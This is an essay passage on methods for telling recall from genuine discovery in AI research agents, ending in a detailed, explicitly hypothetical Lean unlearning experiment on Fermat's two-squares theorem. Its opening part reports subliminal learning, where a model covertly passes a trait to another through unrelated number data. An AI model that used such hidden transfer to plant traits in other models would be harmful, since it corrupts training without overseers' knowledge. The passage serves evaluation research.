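Du and Chung gave Station two more questions with no source paper, and later compared its findings with new human work. This guards better against recall because the matching papers came out in June 2026, five months after the latest training cutoff.

The first question was about subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, a model that likes cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to like cats too. Station's agents trained the second model with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to a fixed model. They found that the trait transferred best when this set was medium-sized. Todd Nief and colleagues reported the same pattern in June. In July, however, Lawrence Feng showed that the pattern disappears if the experimenter tunes the learning rate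 for each size and uses enough data. A grader using the June paper as an answer key would have marked the agents' result correct, even though both results depended on the training settings.

The agents also found that a large set of added weights could transfer the trait if they trained it only in the model's early layers. Du and Chung know of no earlier report of this, so they repeated the experiment, which takes more work than matching claims but tests the finding itself. The second model's preference for cats was 30.2% when only the early layers were trained and 4.4% when all layers were, and four other animals gave similar results.

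The second question was why models that process images sometimes describe things that are not in the image. The agents halved the output of one component in a model's last two layers, which raised its score from 28 to 35 out of 40. Another team published a similar method. On 1,000 new examples, the same model gained only 0.8 percentage points, though another model gained 12.7.

Station ran only once on each question, and people picked out the promising findings before comparing them with the literature. Du and Chung do not report how many findings they passed over, so these matches show what the system can do but not how often it succeeds.

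### Solving a problem in a different way

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can propose solutions to research problems without running experiments or searching. A model turned the abstracts of 1,214 ICLR 2025 papers into problem statements that left out the solutions. Another model then wrote a proposal of three to five sentences for each problem and revised it in response to criticism. A judge model decided whether the proposal was feasible and complete, and whether it matched the published method.

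The best solver, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70–79% of the problems but reproduced the published solution on at most about 19%. Most of the successful proposals differed from the published ones, so Mishra and colleagues infer that the models were engaged in "genuine exploration, not sophisticated recall".

The inference does not follow. The team chose models with training cutoffs before the papers' submission deadline, so that the solutions would not be in their training data. If this worked, even a model that relied entirely on recall would seldom reproduce the solutions, but it could still answer with methods from other papers. One of the team's examples fits this description. The problem was to make a type of neural network better at estimating its own uncertainty. The published solution drew on neuroscience, while both models proposed established statistical methods.

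Matching a published idea would not prove that a model recalled it either. Given a problem about storing tree-like data, two models independently proposed the published idea of using hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which trees fit well. They may have combined two familiar ideas, or one model's training data may have included an early version of the paper.

The gap also depends on how strictly the judge defines a match. Under a looser standard, GPT-OSS-120B's rediscovery rate was 75–84%. "Success" means only that a short proposal looked workable, and nobody implemented any of the proposals. In a separate study, 20 AI researchers preferred the models' proposals to published abstracts for solving the problem and for originality, but their agreement with each other was only fair. The team judged a smaller set of 18 comparisons itself and preferred the published abstract in 17.

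A better test of recall would compare a model's performance on problems whose solutions it had probably read with its performance on equally hard problems whose solutions appeared after its training cutoff. FIRE-Bench attempted this but used too few papers.

### When a model decides whether claims match

All these scores depend on a language model's judgement. Liu and colleagues note that such judges can disagree with each other, favour their own output and give credit for style. In *AInstein*, one judge passed 43.8% of the proposals by the model Qwen-235B, and another passed 67.0%. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, so they were more useful for comparing models than for measuring how often a model succeeds.

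Human checks of these judges have been narrow. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.89 between their automatic method and a person, but this measured only how well the software split a conclusion into claims, not whether GPT-5.2 matched those claims to the paper correctly. In one worrying example, a person listed the claim that accuracy recovers slightly when the document is in the last position, while the software listed a recommendation to put important content first. The check counted these as a match, even though the recovery is what makes the accuracy curve U-shaped.

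Du and Chung did test the final verdicts. One of the planning paper's authors graded six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic grader on 64 of 66 verdicts. This agreement is reassuring for that task, but four of the six reports came from systems that recovered few of the paper's findings, so many of the verdicts were probably easy because the finding was missing. Nobody made the same check for the other two papers.

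### Correct findings that the paper does not contain

Even if the judge matched claims perfectly, the grade would still be limited by what the paper found. In FIRE-Bench, any claim that the paper does not support lowers precision, even if it is true. The team classed only 4.5–10.9% of these unsupported claims, depending on the agent, as plausible alternatives, and 42.0–70.9% as contradicting the paper. But a claim that contradicts the paper is wrong only if the paper's finding also holds under the agent's conditions.

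In the task on racial bias, for example, one agent reported removing the racial clues from the notes and changing only the label, the step that Wang and colleagues say every agent missed. It found no significant difference between groups. Only 182 of its 500 queries gave usable answers, so it may have missed a real effect. The benchmark treated a very similar conclusion as an error. To find out whether the agent was wrong, someone would have to repeat the experiment with more data.

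Other contradictions are probably mistakes. One source paper is titled *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, but an agent reported that GPT-4o's score on 30 arithmetic questions rose from 63% to 97% after it reviewed its own answers twice. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 83% on its first attempt, so the 63% may be low because the agent's program misread some of GPT-4o's answers. A grader can find such an error by reading the results, but not by comparing the claim with the paper.

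Station's scoring neither penalises nor credits extra findings. It can also reward a particular method. One part of the planning paper's findings counts only if the agent tested its intervention on game levels designed to have both a short and a long solution. An agent that established the same effect on other levels would lose that point, while one that recalled the paper could build the required levels.

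*TruthInsightBench* (2026) grades claims on their evidence instead of comparing them with an answer key. Agents receive data from 40 published studies in ten fields and decide what to claim. A judge model scores the evidence for each claim, including whether the agent tested other explanations and whether the result holds in other data. A well-supported claim can therefore earn credit even if the original study never made it. Four agents built on the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They documented their evidence well but earned only about 2 of the 15 points for control tests.

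The source studies date from 2018 to 2024, so the model may have been trained on them, and the benchmark's stated procedure only hides them during the test. Scoring the evidence also doesn't establish whether the claim is true. Documentation is worth 45 of the 100 points, so a well-documented false claim could score higher than a poorly documented true one.

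## How should a rediscovery experiment in Lean be designed?

The following example experiment uses a real theorem and a real library, but all its results are invented. It builds on Yang's suggestion to begin with a mid-tier theorem that has a clear dependency structure, for example one from number theory.

The target is Fermat's theorem on sums of two squares. Every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, such as 13 = 3² + 2² and 29 = 5² + 2². The version in Mathlib's *Sums of two squares* also covers the prime 2, which is 1² + 1². The evaluator writes this version into a challenge file for Comparator:

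```
theorem target (p : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p) (h : p % 4 ≠ 3) :
    ∃ a b : ℕ, a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = p := by
  sorry
```

Here p % 4 is the remainder when p is divided by 4, and ∃ means "there exist". The theorem has a neutral name because a familiar one could help the model retrieve a memorized proof.

The evaluator also decides what the model may use. Yang would allow only base axioms and rules of inference, but the model would then have to develop the theory of prime numbers first, and many failures would only reflect the amount of work. A fairer test provides Lean, Python and a stripped copy of Mathlib, without internet access. The library can keep the fact that for each of these primes p, there is a whole number u such that p divides u² + 1. For p = 13, u can be 5, because 5² + 1 = 26 = 2 × 13.

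### A theorem with several proofs

Mathlib's proof uses the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The number 13 is prime among ordinary whole numbers, but here it factors as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), which multiplies out to 3² + 2². The proof shows that every prime covered by the theorem factors this way.

*Sums of Two Squares Visualized* gives a geometric proof that starts from the number u. The points (x, y) with integer coordinates for which p divides x − uy form a regular grid, with an area of p for each point. Rotating the grid by a right angle leaves it unchanged, and the grid consists of squares. If (g, h) is a nonzero grid point closest to the origin, each square has area g² + h², so g² + h² = p. For p = 13 and u = 5, one such point is (−3, 2), and 9 + 4 = 13.

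Roger Heath-Brown found a very different proof in 1971, which Don Zagier condensed into one sentence in 1990. It uses all triples of whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = p. When p = 13, these are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z pairs the first two and leaves the third unpaired. In that triple y = z = 1, so 13 = 3² + (2 × 1)². A second, ingenious way of pairing the triples always leaves exactly one unpaired. The number of triples is therefore odd, so swapping y and z must also leave at least one unpaired.

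A theorem with several proofs makes a more informative test than one with a single proof. If only one proof exists, a model will probably give that proof whether it remembered it or worked it out. Removing the proof's main steps from the library may also leave no practical way to prove the theorem, so a failure would be weak evidence too. With several proofs, the evaluator can see which one the model finds. Zagier's second pairing uses a formula with three cases and terms such as y − x − z, which few people would find by chance, so a proof that includes it is good evidence of recall. The grid and the Gaussian integers are more natural ways to continue from u. Different arguments across repeated attempts are some evidence of derivation.

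The disadvantage is that the evaluator has to remove every known proof from the model. In *Formal verification of Zagier's one-sentence proof*, Dubach and Mühlböck (2021) checked yet another argument, by David Christopher, in the proof assistant Coq. An evaluator may manage to remove a handful of proofs, but could hardly remove the several hundred published proofs of quadratic reciprocity, another famous theorem about primes.

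### Deleting the theorem from Mathlib

Lean's compiled files record which definitions and theorems each proof uses. *DAPS* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extracted these links from Mathlib into a network of more than 275,000 nodes and 6.5 million links. To find everything proved from the target, a program can follow the links backwards, collecting the theorems that use the target, then the theorems that use those, until it finds no more. A theorem or lemma has only three to five direct uses on average, so deleting a mid-level theorem usually leaves most of the library intact, though deleting a basic definition could break much of it.

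A simpler method is to rebuild Lean's environment as it stood just before the target was declared, which excludes everything that depends on the target. Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) test automatic provers this way in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*. They warn that an earlier theorem may already provide an equivalent result.

The two-squares theorem carries this danger. Mathlib's *Gaussian integers* points to a theorem that an ordinary prime stays prime among the Gaussian integers if and only if it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Mathlib also has a lemma that any prime that factors there is a sum of two squares. Together they prove the target in a couple of lines. Neither method removes them, because the target depends on them rather than the other way around. The evaluator has to delete both by hand, along with anything that relies on them, but can keep the general theory of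 Gaussian integers.

The backward search would also miss *Zagier's "one-sentence proof" of Fermat's theorem on sums of two squares*, a file in an archive next to Mathlib's main library that proves almost the same theorem independently. Its opening comment quotes Zagier's whole proof, so if the model can read source files, the evaluator has to delete comments as well as theorems.

Automated search can help find other duplicates. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (Leßmann, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that rewrites every statement into a standard form, ignoring details such as the order of the assumptions and which side of an equation comes first. It then compares statements whose forms have the same fingerprint, and Lean's kernel checks a proof that each matching pair is equivalent. In about half an hour, the tool searched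 286,264 statements in Mathlib and two related libraries and found 1,747 redundant proofs. Mathlib's own duplicate checker missed 1,020 of the 1,742 independent pairs that the tool reported.

The tool finds only certain kinds of equivalence, and it doesn't look for more general theorems. It would not match the two versions of the two-squares theorem, because Zagier's version assumes that the remainder is 1, while the target assumes only that it is not 3. To find such cases, the evaluator can use a search engine that matches by meaning, such as *Lean Finder* (2025), and have people or language models inspect the results. *ProofEvolve* (2026) used five language models to compare test theorems with similar library entries, and discarded any test theorem that at least two of them flagged.

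The evaluator can then test the stripped library with a prover that has no language model and so no memory of mathematical texts. If the prover proves the target, the library still contains a shortcut. Bodingbauer and Kovács's tool, for example, passes a Lean goal to Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, and turns the answer into a Lean proof. It proved 96,289 of 196,083 Mathlib theorems within ten seconds each, but it was given the lemmas used in the original proofs, which made the task much easier. The evaluator should therefore supply likely lemmas, perhaps using *LeanSearch v2* (2026), which tries to find all the library lemmas that a proof needs. A failure is weaker evidence that no shortcut remains, since the tool failed on about half the theorems even with the right lemmas.

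### Training data split by dependency

An evaluator who trains a small prover on Lean proofs can keep the target out of its training data. Researchers who build provers have a similar task when they divide Mathlib into training and test theorems. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) showed why a random division is unreliable. Mathlib often has blocks of similar theorems, and the paper gives an example of two neighbouring lemmas about quaternions with identical proofs. If one is in the training set, a model can prove the other from memory.

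They therefore made a second division, in which the proof of every test theorem uses at least one premise (an earlier lemma or definition) that no training proof uses. Their prover solved 51.2% of the test theorems under the random division but only 26.3% under the stricter one. Memorization probably explains some of the drop, but not all of it. The success rate of tidy, a Lean tactic that uses fixed rules and learns nothing from the training set, also fell, from 23.8% to 5.3%, so the theorems in the second test set must be harder.

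Later work has used both random and stricter splits. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) set aside 500 test theorems at random. Chen and colleagues kept whole files out of the training data for one of their tests. That would exclude both quaternion lemmas, but it would not be enough for the two-squares theorem, because Zagier's proof and the two lemmas about Gaussian integers are in other files. A rediscovery experiment needs a split that follows the dependencies of a particular theorem, plus a search for equivalents.

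### Removing the theorem from the model

A trained model's weights don't record which facts depend on the target. The evaluator has to list the target and the facts that depend on it (the forget-closure), apply unlearning, and then test what the model still knows, because the results of unlearning are uncertain.

If the evaluator removes only Lean code, the model could still formalise a proof that it remembers in ordinary language, a problem Rute raises in the online discussion *Lean benchmarks for modern (opaque) LLMs* (2024). The closure must therefore include proofs in textbooks, lecture notes and other languages. The table shows one way to match what the evaluator removes from the library with what they remove from the model.

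| Material | In the library | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem and its known proofs | Delete, with comments | Unlearn |
| The rule for which whole numbers are sums of two squares | Delete | Unlearn |
| The two lemmas about primes among the Gaussian integers | Delete | Unlearn |
| The existence of u | Keep | Keep |
| General facts about Gaussian integers, grids and pairings | Keep | Keep |

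The model has to forget how to prove the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, because the challenge file gives the statement. In the algorithm experiment, by contrast, the model had to find the method, so the question couldn't include it.

The list would be easier to draw up for a model with public training data. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) gives IBM's Granite family as an example, since IBM has released its training data, training procedure and weights. The evaluator could search that data for proofs of the theorem, though the search might miss paraphrases and translations.

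### The control conditions

The main comparison gives three models the same target and the same stripped library. The first is the original model, the second has unlearned the two-squares theorem, and the third has unlearned an unrelated theorem of equal difficulty. This control theorem could be Hall's marriage theorem, which gives the condition under which everyone in one group can have a different acceptable partner from another group. The control should be about as common in textbooks as the target, and the original model should prove the two about as often. The evaluator should use the same amount of unlearning for both.

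Zhao and colleagues could add a similar control to their algorithm experiment without any new unlearning, because they already have a separate model for each algorithm they removed. For example, they could give the Moore vote task to the model that has unlearned KMP.

The evaluator then gives all three models graded hints. In Lean, a hint can be a lemma that the theorem takes as an extra assumption. *TheoremBench* (2026) supplies earlier results this way, and they helped only models that could make use of them. For the two-squares theorem, a mild hint might suggest looking at the grid of points, a stronger one might supply the lemma that the grid consists of squares, and the strongest would be a complete proof in ordinary language. If the stripped model cannot turn a complete proof into Lean, it may have failed earlier for reasons unrelated to finding the idea.

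Leak probes look for surviving knowledge of the proofs. The evaluator should ask about the same step in several ways, for example:

- How can one use Gaussian integers to show that 29 is a sum of two squares?
- What happens to the solutions of x² + 4yz = p when y and z change places?
- Which primes can be the squared length of a line between two points with whole coordinates, and why?

The evaluator should also ask in other languages and give the model the first lines of a known Lean proof to continue. The model should answer at once, since with enough time it might derive the step instead of recalling it.

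For the relearning test, the evaluator briefly trains copies of the models on other number theory, such as 50 steps on proofs unrelated to sums of squares. This training could not teach a model the missing proof. If the stripped model's success rate rises from 40% to 80% and the control model's hardly changes, much of the knowledge was probably still in the stripped model's weights.

### Calculating the effect of losing the theorem

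Suppose that the evaluator obtains these results when the models have no hints.

| Model | Success on the target | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | |
| After unlearning Hall's theorem | 85% | −7 points |
| After unlearning the two-squares theorem | 40% | −52 points |

The fall of 7 points in the control model estimates the general damage from unlearning. Subtracting it from the fall of 52 points leaves the effect of losing the target:

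(92 − 40) − (92 − 85) = 45 points.

With 200 attempts by each model, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 37 to 53 points, and with 20 attempts each it is about 18 to 72. These intervals cover only the variation between attempts. Another unlearning run could produce a rather different model, so the evaluator should repeat the unlearning several times for both theorems.

The subtraction also assumes that both kinds of unlearning do the same general damage. Unlearning a theorem about primes may harm a model's other number theory more than unlearning Hall's theorem does. The 45 points would then include some of that harm. Testing both models on other theorems about primes would help reveal the difference. Unlearning may also have taught the model to avoid the right idea, which the control does not measure.

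The 45-point figure estimates how much the original model's success rate depended on having the material that the evaluator removed. It does not measure the share of the model's successes that came from recall, because the model may have recalled a proof in every successful attempt, including many in which it could have derived one.

### The remaining 40%

The remaining successes may come from derivation, but the model may also have kept some memory of a proof. Suppose it reveals a key step in 10% of its answers to the leak probes. If the model recalls such steps equally often in the main test, and this leads to a proof 92% of the time, memory accounts for about 9 of the 40 points.

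But a long attempt may give the model many chances to remember. With a 10% leak rate and five independent chances, the probability that it remembers at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and memory could then account for about 38 of the 40 points. At a leak rate of 1%, memory could account for less than 5 points. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 300 independent answers without a leak.

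The proofs themselves can also provide evidence of recall. If 30 of the 80 successful proofs use Zagier's second pairing, the evaluator should attribute those 30 to recall, whatever the probes found. The model may also have partly remembered some of the other 50.

Even if all the evidence suggests that the model derived the theorem, it did so from u and the general theory in the library. Fermat's contemporaries had no theory of Gaussian integers, so they would have needed to achieve much more. The model also learns from the challenge file that the theorem is worth proving, and recognizing this is often an important part of a discovery.

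### Deciding in advance how to interpret the results

A leak or damage to the model can make a result inconclusive, so the evaluator should allow for inconclusive results and set the thresholds before the first attempt. The thresholds below are examples.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The stripped model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts, 300 probes reveal no leak, brief relearning makes little difference, and most of the proofs have no distinctive features of a known proof | Evidence that the model can derive the theorem |
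| The stripped model loses at least 30 points more than the control model, and a complete proof in words restores most of the loss | Evidence that the original model relied on recall |
| The stripped model succeeds, but the probes or the relearning test reveal a stored proof | Inconclusive about derivation |
| The stripped model fails even with a complete proof in words | Inconclusive, because of possible damage |
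| The control model loses more than 10 points | Inconclusive, because the unlearning was too destructive |
| An automatic prover without a language model proves the target from the stripped library | Invalid test; the evaluator must repair the library and start again |

One experiment can provide evidence of both recall and derivation. In the example, if the hints restored most of the loss, a fall 45 points larger than the control's would suggest that the original model relied heavily on memory. If the probes and the relearning test found nothing, the remaining 40% would suggest that it can sometimes do without memory. If the leak rate were 10%, only the first conclusion would hold.

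### What to publish

Mossel would require anyone who credits an AI system with a discovery to publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model and the full log of prompts and responses. Developers update many commercial models continually, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. An unlearning experiment needs a model with open weights anyway, so the evaluator can publish both the original and stripped versions, and others can look for leaks the evaluator missed.

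The evaluator should also publish the exact version of Mathlib, the list of deleted declarations, the unlearning data and the leak probes. Testing three models at four levels of help (none and three grades of hint), with 200 attempts per model at each level, would produce 2,400 attempts. Publishing the transcript and cost of every attempt, including the failures, would answer Tao's complaints about reporting bias and undisclosed costs.

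The evaluator should publish the table of interpretations, with a date, before the tests begin. Readers can then check that they did not choose the thresholds to fit the results.
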